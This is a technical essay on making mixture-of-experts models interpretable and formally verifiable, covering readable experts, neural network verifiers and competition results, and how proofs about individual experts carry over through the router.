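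Even if each expert is readable, there can be too many to read. A 20-layer model with Monet's design would have over five million experts. A language model could label them all, but nobody could read all the labels, let alone work out how the experts combine on a given input. People could still search the labels for a topic they care about, such as toxic language, but they would find only what they thought to look for. Park and colleagues did something similar when they removed the 4.1% of experts whose selection was most closely associated with toxic text. The probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt fell from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general tests.

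Individual units therefore seem likely to stay readable in somewhat larger models, since nothing in these designs obviously requires a small model. It's much less likely that anyone could read a large model as a whole.

### Experts that are readable by their form

Another approach is to build experts from models that people can read directly, such as decision trees or short formulas. These experts don't need labels, because the tree or formula shows what they compute.

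*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022), by Ismail and colleagues, combines several such models with an "assignment module" that acts as the router. One expert might be a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, and another might be a decision tree. When the system is in use, the module picks one expert for each case, so each prediction comes from a single expert rather than a blend of several. For data that arrive over time, the module also uses each expert's recent errors.

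In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) combine decision trees with two kinds of classifier that draw straight or curved boundaries. They report accuracy competitive with random forests, which average the votes of many trees and are a strong standard method for tabular data.

A small example shows how a mixture of trees can be simpler than one tree. Suppose a warehouse robot's speed is always a whole number from 1 to 8 metres per second. If the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres is less than twice the speed, the robot should brake, hard if its speed is above 4 and gently if not. If the obstacle is further away, the robot should coast on a wet floor and keep its speed on a dry one.

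A mixture needs only three tests. The router uses a linear rule to check whether the distance is less than twice the speed. Depending on the result, one tree checks the speed or the other checks the floor.

An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time, so it can't compare distance with speed directly. It has to find the exact speed, which takes seven tests in three levels, and then test distance against a different limit for each of the eight speeds. Each of the eight "far" branches also needs its own test of the floor. That makes 23 tests, and a reader would have to notice that the eight distance limits follow a single rule.

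This example suits the mixture because the real rule has a sloping boundary between two simple regimes. If the robot had 50 sensors and the router gave each a different weight, the router would still be linear but much harder to read.

In *MoËT* (short for "mixture of expert trees"), Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to control a system by trial and error, then trained a mixture of decision trees to imitate it. In the version where the router picks one tree, each decision is made by comparing linear scores to choose the tree, then following one path through it. The researchers could translate such a mixture into logical formulas for an automated solver, which would be far harder to do with the original network. A proof about the mixture does not carry over to the network it imitates.

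Simple experts seldom handle every case well. *Route, Interpret, Repeat* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts with a trained image classifier and adds simple experts in stages. A selector picks out the images that a simple expert can handle, and the expert explains them with logical rules about concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Another network takes the remaining images, and the procedure is repeated on that network until the simple experts cover as many images as the researchers want. Ismail and colleagues similarly let a pre-trained neural network serve as one of the experts. They add a separate first router that controls whether the network is used, because a single router tended to select it over the readable experts.

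In either system, the share of cases that readable experts handle can be misleading, because if they handle 90% of cases, the other 10% are probably the hardest and may include the ones for which people most want an explanation. These methods also need inputs or intermediate concepts that already have names. That is realistic for a table of medical measurements, but no one has a list of named concepts that covers everything a language model does.

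### A readable expert under an unreadable router

The assignment module of Ismail and colleagues can be an interpretable model or a neural network. If it is a neural network, people know what each expert would do with a given input but not which expert will handle it.

Suppose the warehouse robot's router is a neural network. We can still read both trees, and after any decision we can see which tree made it and why, which is useful for an investigation. But we can't predict whether the robot will brake for an obstacle three metres ahead, because the router might select the tree that only tests the floor. If an explanation has to predict behaviour on new inputs, we can explain each expert but not the robot as a whole.

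Readable experts still help people narrow down what the system can do. If the router picks only one expert for each input, the output must be one that some expert would give. With only a few experts, people can run all of them on an input. Where the experts agree, the router's choice doesn't affect the output, so people need to study the router only where they disagree. This shortcut doesn't work for Monet, which has far too many experts to compare and blends the outputs of the ones it selects.

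A router can also follow a rule that is easy to state and still be hard to predict. MoE-X's router chooses the experts that will probably have the fewest active neurons. A reader can't work out from this rule alone whether a recipe will go to expert 3 or expert 7, because that depends on thousands of trained parameters.

Work by Lasy and colleagues suggests that, for ordinary language models, part of the difficulty is describing routing in words. Features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the router's choices in gpt-oss-20b with an F1 score of 0.73, while written descriptions based on such features scored 0.49. The two tests differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much information the descriptions lose.

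### From a network to a program

The most radical way to make an expert that people can both read and prove things about is to replace its network with ordinary computer code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for very small networks in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks.

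The method first simplifies the network, then looks for a pattern in the values the network's memory takes. If these values form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, the method replaces them with whole numbers or bits. It then records how the memory and output change with each input, searches for a short formula that fits the record, and writes that formula as Python code.

For example, a network that adds two binary numbers from right to left only has to store whether there is a 1 to carry, so its memory could settle into two clusters. Two new digits and the carry give eight cases to record, which all fit one rule: add the three values, write down the remainder after division by two, and carry 1 if the sum is at least two. People can read this rule and prove that it works for numbers of any length, even if the network was trained only on short ones.

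The method solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without information from inside the networks, solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not. These networks and tasks are tiny, whereas a single OLMoE expert has about 6.3 million parameters. Its activations may not form neat clusters, and there may be no short program that describes what it does. Much of what a language model learns may be a huge collection of loose associations, in which case an accurate program could be as long and unreadable as the network.

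Max Tegmark, one of the researchers on that project, has argued for making such programs the end product. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Omohundro propose using powerful AI to help produce code and a proof that the code meets a specification. People would then run the code instead of the network. The argument relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A small, trusted program can check the proof even if nobody trusts or understands the AI that found it.

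This proposal covers two activities that are easy to confuse. One is extracting a program from a network to find out what the network has learned, so the program should match the network, including its mistakes. The other is generating a program from a specification, so the program should do what people asked for, whether or not any network works that way.

Suppose an expert sorts lists of numbers correctly except that it drops repeated values. A faithful program extracted from it would drop them too, and a reader could see the fault. An AI asked to write a sorting program with a proof could produce one that never drops anything. The generated program would be safer to use and could replace the expert, but only the extracted program would explain how the expert works.

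Generation is also the more practical approach today, since AI systems already write a great deal of software, but it needs a precise specification. "Return the same numbers in increasing order" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a formal definition of a good summary or a sound medical judgement. In a mixture, developers could replace the experts whose tasks they can specify, such as arithmetic or unit conversion, and leave the rest as networks. The router would still have to identify which questions need the verified code.

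## Verifying one submodel

Developers who want to keep an expert's network, rather than replace it with verified code, have to prove properties of its trained parameters. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof or for a counterexample. The best verifiers can handle some networks with more parameters than an expert layer, but an expert layer is harder to verify than one would expect from its size.

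### How a verifier works

Take a network with two neurons:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification says that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step from those at the step before. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, and since 2 is more than 1.5, the method returns "unknown".

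The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because it adds the highest outputs of two neurons that can't both be high. The first neuron outputs 1 only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, and the second neuron then outputs 0. Interval bounds track the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on one another.

Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1$ is smaller, the first neuron outputs 0 and $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

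This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region of inputs. If the bound doesn't prove the specification, it splits the region and bounds each piece, and it keeps splitting the pieces that remain undecided. It usually searches for counterexamples as well, since a single one disproves the specification. The verifier can split the ranges of the inputs instead of the signs of the neurons. Cutting both inputs at 0.5 gives four squares, and interval bounds show that the output is at most 1 on each, so this also proves the specification, but with four pieces instead of two.

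Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, a straight line from 0 at one end to 1 at the other never falls below the neuron's output, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le (z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, and the verifier gets the exact maximum without splitting anything. But linear bounds aren't always exact. The line is 0.5 too high when $z$ is 0, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split. Splitting helps because more neurons stay on or off throughout a smaller region, and those neurons need no estimate.

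### Why some proofs take so long

Suppose a network adds up 30 copies of $f$, each with its own pair of inputs, and the specification limits the total to 30. The interval upper bound on the total starts at 60. Splitting one pair lowers the bound by 1, so the verifier has to split all 30 pairs in every branch, which produces $2^{30}$ cases, or more than a billion.

A verifier that treated each copy separately would need only 60 cases, and one that used linear bounds would need no splits. So a better method can sometimes avoid the explosion, but no known method avoids it for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, here a counterexample, is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods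 for all of them.

Building a network out of a logic puzzle helps show why networks can be this hard to verify. The task in the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is satisfied. This problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that encode such puzzles.

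A simple encoding uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ then outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is 0 only if every condition holds. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also adds up $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over every input $x$. Each term is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Inputs that make both sums 0 are a solution to the puzzle. Proving that no such inputs exist therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

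All known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case, but NP-completeness doesn't prove that every method must, because mathematicians haven't ruled out a fast one. It also doesn't measure how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

Katz and colleagues' own solver took advantage of this. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver first lets the inputs and outputs of ReLU neurons contradict each other, repairs the contradictions one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when repairs aren't enough. It often needs few splits. Katz and colleagues reported that it could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Verifiers have since improved a great deal. Some of the early problems, about networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds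 per problem.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year on 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets.

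Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The average limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the set of problems. Many specifications require that small changes to an image leave its label the same. Others require an output to rise when a certain input rises, a controller to keep a machine in safe states, or predictions about a power grid to stay close to its physical limits.

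The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | What had to stay the same or behave sensibly | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class of a sentence when someone rewords it | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
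| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label when pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction when sensor readings change | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label when pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The label when pixels change slightly | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

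Competitors vote on which problem sets go into the main track, and the winning team helped propose seven of the 24, so the 94% does not estimate how often verification would work on a network someone needed. Nearly a third of all the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner solved 91%.

The competition also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The gap in proofs is partly because the proposers of some sets had removed problems that linear bounds alone can prove. Still, the results suggest that finding faults is often fairly easy, while proving that there are none usually takes the methods that need more computation.

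Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. One set uses image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in every pixel classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%, so a stronger guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. Even with this training, the winner solved only 38 of the set's 60 problems, although the proposer had chosen many of them because they were hard.

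A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. Ladner and colleagues gave a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties. The winner received one, on a set where the proposers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck's record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the tool is always correct, because mistakes that no other tool exposes aren't penalized.

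Verifiers could instead produce a proof that a small, trusted program can check, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit may fall on either side of it depending on the software.

### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition were harder to verify than VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they sort small photographs into ten classes with about 60% accuracy. The proposers had already cut the number of layers and heads and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps to make verification feasible. The comparison with VGG-16 is not entirely fair, because the proposers also removed the easiest problems, but it shows that parameter count is a poor predictor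 of how hard a proof will be.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. This result needs independent confirmation because the proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other problem sets.

Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $x$ and at most $y$, so either can serve as a linear upper bound. But each bound is loose for some values. When $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, the product is 0, which $y$ matches exactly, but $x$ gives a bound of 1. The reverse holds when $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1.

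The smaller of the two bounds is always at least as good as either alone, but it is not linear, and if both were carried through every layer, the number of combinations would grow rapidly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller of $x$ and $y$ as $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. They can then apply the linear bounds that other researchers have refined for ReLU neurons.

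Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of Google's language model BERT. None of the ten generates text. The specification required the classification to stay the same when the vectors for chosen words moved by up to a certain distance. On most of the 1,400 tasks, the new bounds were tighter than those of the previous best method, but they took more computation. Even so, Liu and colleagues write that the verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage".

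### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

People who understand how a network works may be able to prove something about it by examining fewer cases. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy, for example that the model is right on at least 90% of all possible lists. A proven minimum accuracy is a weaker guarantee than a proof that the model meets a specification for every list.

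Suppose each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, so a computer could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all of them. With ten numbers there would be more than $10^{18}$ lists, too many for this to be practical.

Now suppose researchers find that the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. They can check from the parameters that a larger number always gets more attention than a smaller one, which involves only 2,016 pairs of numbers, however long the list is. They can also check that each number raises its own score when the model attends to it. The rest of the proof has to show that other effects, such as attention to smaller numbers, are too weak to change the answer.

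Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also found that the proof can be used to test the explanation, because if an explanation misses something important, the minimum accuracy proved from it is much lower than the real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing explanations and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

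The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors", the small effects that an explanation leaves out and that follow no obvious pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case, in which these errors all add up. For example, 100 errors of at most 0.01 each could total 1. If they were independent and spread evenly between -0.01 and 0.01, their total would typically be about 0.06. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to accept arguments about the typical case instead of worst-case proofs.

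They also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. Their models had one layer, with attention but no feed-forward networks. A mixture of experts divides up the feed-forward part of a transformer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on experts.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use verification methods to check an explanation. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a specification that a head's strongest attention must stay on the same token however the input vectors change within a small region.

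On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the first head attended to the right place in all 60 and the second in 36. Zhang and colleagues then considered changes of up to 0.0005 in every entry of the input vectors. They could certify that the first head's strongest attention stayed on the same token in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the second head in only one. The description "looks for the repeated name" therefore seems far more dependable for the first head than for the second. The second head's attention may still be stable in the other 59 sentences, because the bounds may be too loose to certify it.

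The permitted changes were also very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't show what happens when someone replaces a word.

Zhang and colleagues extend the method to whole models with up to 355 million parameters, far more than the transformers in the competition. But the results depend on an estimate of how much the model departs from a linear approximation, which they obtain by sampling and then increase by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. This makes the results credible, but not strict proofs, because a sample can miss the worst case. A fully proved limit on the error exists, but in a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. On the largest model, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41% of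 cases, although an extensive search found no counterexample in 91%.

### How large one expert is

Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, its token vectors have 2,048 entries and each expert chosen by the router has 1,408 neurons. Each expert has three matrices, two to compute the activations and one to produce the output, so its number of parameters is

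$$3 \times 2048 \times 1408 = 8{,}650{,}752.$$

The expert has about 8.7 million parameters, more than twice as many as the 100-class image classifiers in the competition but only about a sixteenth as many as VGG-16. The competition's winner solved 80% of those classifiers, so size alone doesn't rule out verifying the expert. The expert also has only one layer of neurons, so loose bounds can't build up much. Verifying the whole model would be harder, because it has 60 such experts in each of its 24 layers, or 1,440 in total.

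Two other features make the expert harder to verify than a ReLU network of the same size. Its neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so splitting a neuron's range at zero doesn't make the function linear on each side. Each neuron also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which creates the same difficulty as in attention. The best verifiers can bound such operations, but they have to approximate curved surfaces and may need many more splits.

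Splitting the inputs instead is practical only for networks with few inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs and $2^{2048}$ for one with 2,048. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a layer taken from inside a language model, so the competition offers no direct evidence of how a verifier would perform on one.

### The missing specification

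The more basic difficulty is deciding which inputs the proof must cover and which outputs are acceptable, and a faster verifier would not remove it.

Nobody knows exactly which vectors can reach an expert, but transformers normally rescale each vector first, which sets a crude limit. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that one common form of rescaling keeps each of the $d$ entries within $\sqrt{d-1}$ of zero, before the model applies its trained adjustments. For a vector of 2,048 entries, this limit is about 45. The same rescaling gives the entries a typical size of about 1, so the limit allows an enormous range of vectors that no text would ever produce. An expert may behave badly on some of those without affecting any user.

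In principle, a verifier could calculate a tighter range by starting from all permitted texts and bounding the outputs of every layer before the expert. But that would mean verifying a large part of the transformer first, which dividing the model was meant to avoid.

Another option is to collect the vectors that the router sends to the expert and draw a box around them. The competition used similar boxes for its sentence classifiers, one of which helps detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting vectors. The classifier had to give every point in the box the same label. The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

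But a counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The box may also leave out a wording that nobody thought of. Both problems are likely to be worse for an expert layer. A box with 2,048 dimensions includes every combination of high and low values, even if the entries in real vectors always rise and fall together. A text unlike those in the sample could still produce a vector outside the box. A verifier can avoid the box by checking a small region around a single vector, but the certificate then covers only that region, and a nearby vector might not even go to the same expert.

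The output is at least as difficult to specify, because whether an output vector is good depends on the other experts and on all the later layers. Limiting the vector's length would not be enough, since a short vector can still point in a harmful direction, and the limit might rule out long vectors that are good.

Comparing two networks is more useful. In 2026, the competition introduced a format for specifications that can refer to several networks at once. Developers who compress an expert to save memory could use it to require that the compressed version's output always stays close to the original's. Proving this would be worthwhile, but the compressed version would still have the original's faults.

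An explanation could also supply a specification, as it did for the attention heads. For example, Herbst and colleagues labelled an expert in the last layer of OLMoE as closing LaTeX brackets. If a probe detects an open bracket when a certain weighted sum of the vector's entries is above 2, the specification could be that the expert must make a closing bracket more likely for every such vector. This is precise enough for a verifier. But the proof wouldn't cover any open brackets the probe misses, and no verifier could detect that omission from the expert alone. The proof also wouldn't establish what the expert does with all its other inputs.

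### Submodels with natural specifications

A specialist model with physical inputs can avoid both problems. One set in the competition contains networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last, based on sensor readings during flight. Engineers know what each reading measures and which values are possible. They can state how the prediction should behave, for example that it must stay within a certain range when the readings are within certain limits. The winner solved all 62 problems in the set, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

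Some specifications cover every situation that a submodel can face. In another set, each network combines a controller with a model of the machine it controls and a function that marks which states are safe. The states have two to six dimensions, such as position and speed, and the specification applies to every state within fixed limits. The winner proved that six of the networks met the specification and found counterexamples for the other six. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but a proof about one of them gives engineers useful information.

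Most specialist language models don't have this advantage. Developers can in principle list the texts that a medical model may receive, but they have no formal definition of good medical advice. They can specify narrower tasks, such as recognising a request for medical advice. The sentence classifiers are an attempt at this, and a larger system could use one to screen its inputs. But the proof covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that turns sentences into vectors.

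The competition's format has had trouble with the component that chooses among a collection of specialists. One set comes from database software in which a first network chooses which of several others will locate a record. Verifiers didn't support this kind of selection well, so the set's proposers trained a single, larger network to do the whole job and submitted that instead.

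## Verifying the router together with the experts

If a verifier proves that every expert in a mixture meets a specification, the mixture may meet it too, depending on the specification, how the router combines the experts' outputs, and which inputs each proof covers. Some specifications can be verified for the mixture without examining the router.

### When proofs about experts carry over

A set of outputs is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. If the set of allowed outputs for an input is convex and contains every active expert's output, and the router's weights are non-negative and add up to one, then the set also contains the mixture's output.

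This is easiest to show for a set defined by linear limits of the form $a^{\top}y \le b$. If every active expert respects a limit, then

$$a^{\top}y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,a^{\top}E_i(x) \;\le\; \sum_i g_i(x)\,b = b.$$

The inequality requires non-negative weights, and the last step requires that they add up to one. Linear limits can describe any convex set that includes its own boundary, so the argument applies to all such sets. If a verifier proves for each of 60 experts that the braking force stays between 0 and 100, the combined braking force also stays in that range for every router with such weights, even one that is badly trained or that an attacker has altered.

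If the router gives one expert all the weight, as when a system sends each query to a single specialist model, the output is that expert's output, so the allowed set doesn't have to be convex.

Blending experts' outputs can violate a specification that allows each output but rules out values between them. The vehicle whose experts steered safely left and right of an obstacle drove into it when the router averaged their outputs, because the safe directions form two separate ranges and the average falls between them.

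A mixture can also choose an answer that none of its experts would choose. Suppose that a system must never approve an incomplete application, and that each expert scores three answers: approve, reject, and ask for more information. For an incomplete application, one expert gives scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it rejects. Another gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it asks for more information. With equal weights, the mixture's scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so it approves.

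If the specification had instead required the system to reject, the proofs would also have held for the blended output, because when every expert scores "reject" above each alternative, "reject" also has the highest weighted average score. Blending therefore preserves proofs that the experts always give a particular answer. It may not preserve proofs that they never give a particular answer, and many safety requirements are that some answer must never be given.

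### Weights, jumps and the wrong inputs

The active experts' weights don't add up to one if the router takes the softmax over all the experts before it selects and the model doesn't rescale them. With router scores of 2, 1 and −1 and two active experts, the weights total just under 0.97. If both experts output 9 and the specification requires at least 9, the mixture outputs about 8.7 and violates it. With four active experts out of 60, the total could in theory be as low as 4/60, or about 0.07. The proofs about the experts still carry over to the mixture if the set of allowed outputs is convex and contains zero, because the missing weight then acts like an extra expert that always outputs zero.

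Shared experts create the opposite problem if the layer adds their output in full. If a shared expert's output and the weighted average of the other experts' outputs both lie between 0 and 1, their sum can be as high as 2.

The convexity rule covers specifications that concern one input at a time, but not stability, which compares the outputs for two nearby inputs. Suppose that one expert always outputs 0, another always outputs 10, and the router picks the one with the higher score. Each expert is stable because its output never changes. But where the scores are equal, the smallest change to the input can move the mixture's output from 0 to 10.

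*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* classifies such jumps by how many experts are tied and proposes a way to smooth them that adds little computation. Smoothing removes the jumps, but the output can still change very steeply.

An expert may also be sound only on the inputs meant for it. Let $X_i$ be the set of inputs covered by the proof about expert $i$. The proof is enough only if the router never uses the expert outside that set:

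$$g_i(x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \in X_i.$$

If a router picks one expert by comparing linear scores, expert $i$ runs only when its score is at least as high as every other score. Each comparison is a linear constraint on the input, so a verifier can add these constraints to the proof and check the expert only on inputs the router would send to it. This is harder when the router picks four of 60 experts, because an expert can then run with any three of the other 59. That gives 32,509 combinations for each expert, each with its own constraints.

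Even a successful proof of this kind doesn't show that the router picks the best expert. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that researchers rarely evaluate this directly. Their test holds a language model fixed and compares the router's choice for a token with sampled alternatives that take the same amount of computation. A choice is better if it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The test can reveal poor routing on the texts tested but can't rule out poor routing on others.

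### How many routes there are

Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B routes each token to four of 60 experts in each layer, which allows 487,635 combinations per layer. Over the model's 24 layers, a token has more than $10^{136}$ conceivable routes.

A verifier doesn't need to check every combination of experts, because only a few may be possible for a small set of inputs. Suppose the router runs the two experts with the highest scores. If, for these inputs, expert 1's score always lies between 4 and 5, the scores of experts 2 and 3 lie between 2 and 3, and all the others stay below 1, then expert 1 always runs with either expert 2 or expert 3. The verifier has two cases to check, and each is a network with a fixed set of experts, which existing methods can handle if it is small enough.

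Near a single vector, the check is even simpler. If expert $i$'s score exceeds expert $j$'s by $m$, no change to the vector shorter than

$$\frac{m}{\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert}$$

can reverse their order, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the rows of the router's matrix for the two experts. With a lead of 0.5 and rows that differ by a vector of length 10, the order is safe against any change shorter than 0.05. Checking that a set of four experts stays selected takes 4 × 56 = 224 such comparisons.

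This works well for one layer with a known input. But a proof about text has to follow the uncertainty through every layer, and attention also spreads it between tokens. As the bounds widen, the router could select more experts, and accounting for each of them widens the bounds on the next layer. In practice, the selection is also sensitive to changes in the input. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that altering the input changed the selected set of experts for more than half of the tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

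### A limit on how fast the output can change

Instead of following every route, we can try to limit how much the output changes when the input changes a little. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, derived a bound for mixtures in which every expert runs and a softmax sets the weights:

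$$L \;\le\; \max_i L_i \;+\; \sup_x \left\lVert \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)\,\bigl(s_i - \bar{s}(x)\bigr) \right\rVert .$$

Here $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$, and $\bar{s}(x)$ is the average of the router's rows, weighted by $g_i(x)$. The first term comes from the experts, and the second from the router's changing weights. With two experts, the quantity inside the second term becomes

$$g_1 g_2\,\lvert E_1 - E_2\rvert\,\lVert s_1 - s_2\rVert .$$

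It is close to zero when one expert has nearly all the weight or when the experts agree. It is largest when they have equal weights and very different outputs.

For the constant experts that output 0 and 10, the first term is zero. If the router's rows differ by a vector of length 8, the second term is ¼ × 10 × 8 = 20, so changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by up to 0.2. Making the rows a hundred times longer raises the second term to 2,000 and makes the weights shift almost abruptly from one expert to the other. The bound grows without limit as the rows grow, so it can't cover routers that simply pick the top experts. Puigcerver and colleagues state that mixtures with such routers "are not continuous".

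They also asked whether dividing the data could make each expert less sensitive than one undivided model. For linear models, this depends on the data. If the inputs sent to different experts are at right angles to one another, the undivided model has to combine all the experts' slopes, so two experts with slopes of length 3 and 4 correspond to an undivided model with a slope of length 5. With $E$ experts whose slopes have equal length, each expert is less sensitive than the undivided model by a factor of $\sqrt{E}$, which is 4 for 16 experts.

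In their opposite case, the experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same target. If the target is 1 for inputs of both 1 and −1, the experts learn slopes of 1 and −1, whereas the undivided model learns a slope of 0. The undivided model is insensitive only because it fails to fit the data and outputs 0 for every input, so its insensitivity isn't a good argument for leaving the model undivided.

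Puigcerver and colleagues tested image classifiers that select two of 32 experts in half of their layers. They searched for small changes to the pixels that would cause errors. Over a wide range of attack strengths, the mixture made fewer errors than the ordinary transformer it was based on. An ordinary transformer needed about 44% more computation per image to roughly match the mixture.

The predictions stayed fairly stable under attack, but the selected experts changed a great deal, even though the paper refers to "good router stability". In the first mixture layer, the strongest attack changed the selection by about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means the same experts and 1 means entirely different ones. Replacing one of the two experts for about three quarters of the tokens would produce that value. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts competing for the same input often have similar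 outputs for it, so a switch does little harm.

If so, stability and separation conflict, since experts are easiest to tell apart when they do different things. The researchers note that too much overlap would also waste the model's capacity. The evidence comes from attacks rather than proofs, so it doesn't rule out a harmful switch that the attacks missed.

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives certificates for mixtures and concludes that, when the experts are complex networks, their own Lipschitz constants mainly determine how robust the mixture is. That may be true of trained networks, but the example of the two constant experts shows that it isn't true in general.

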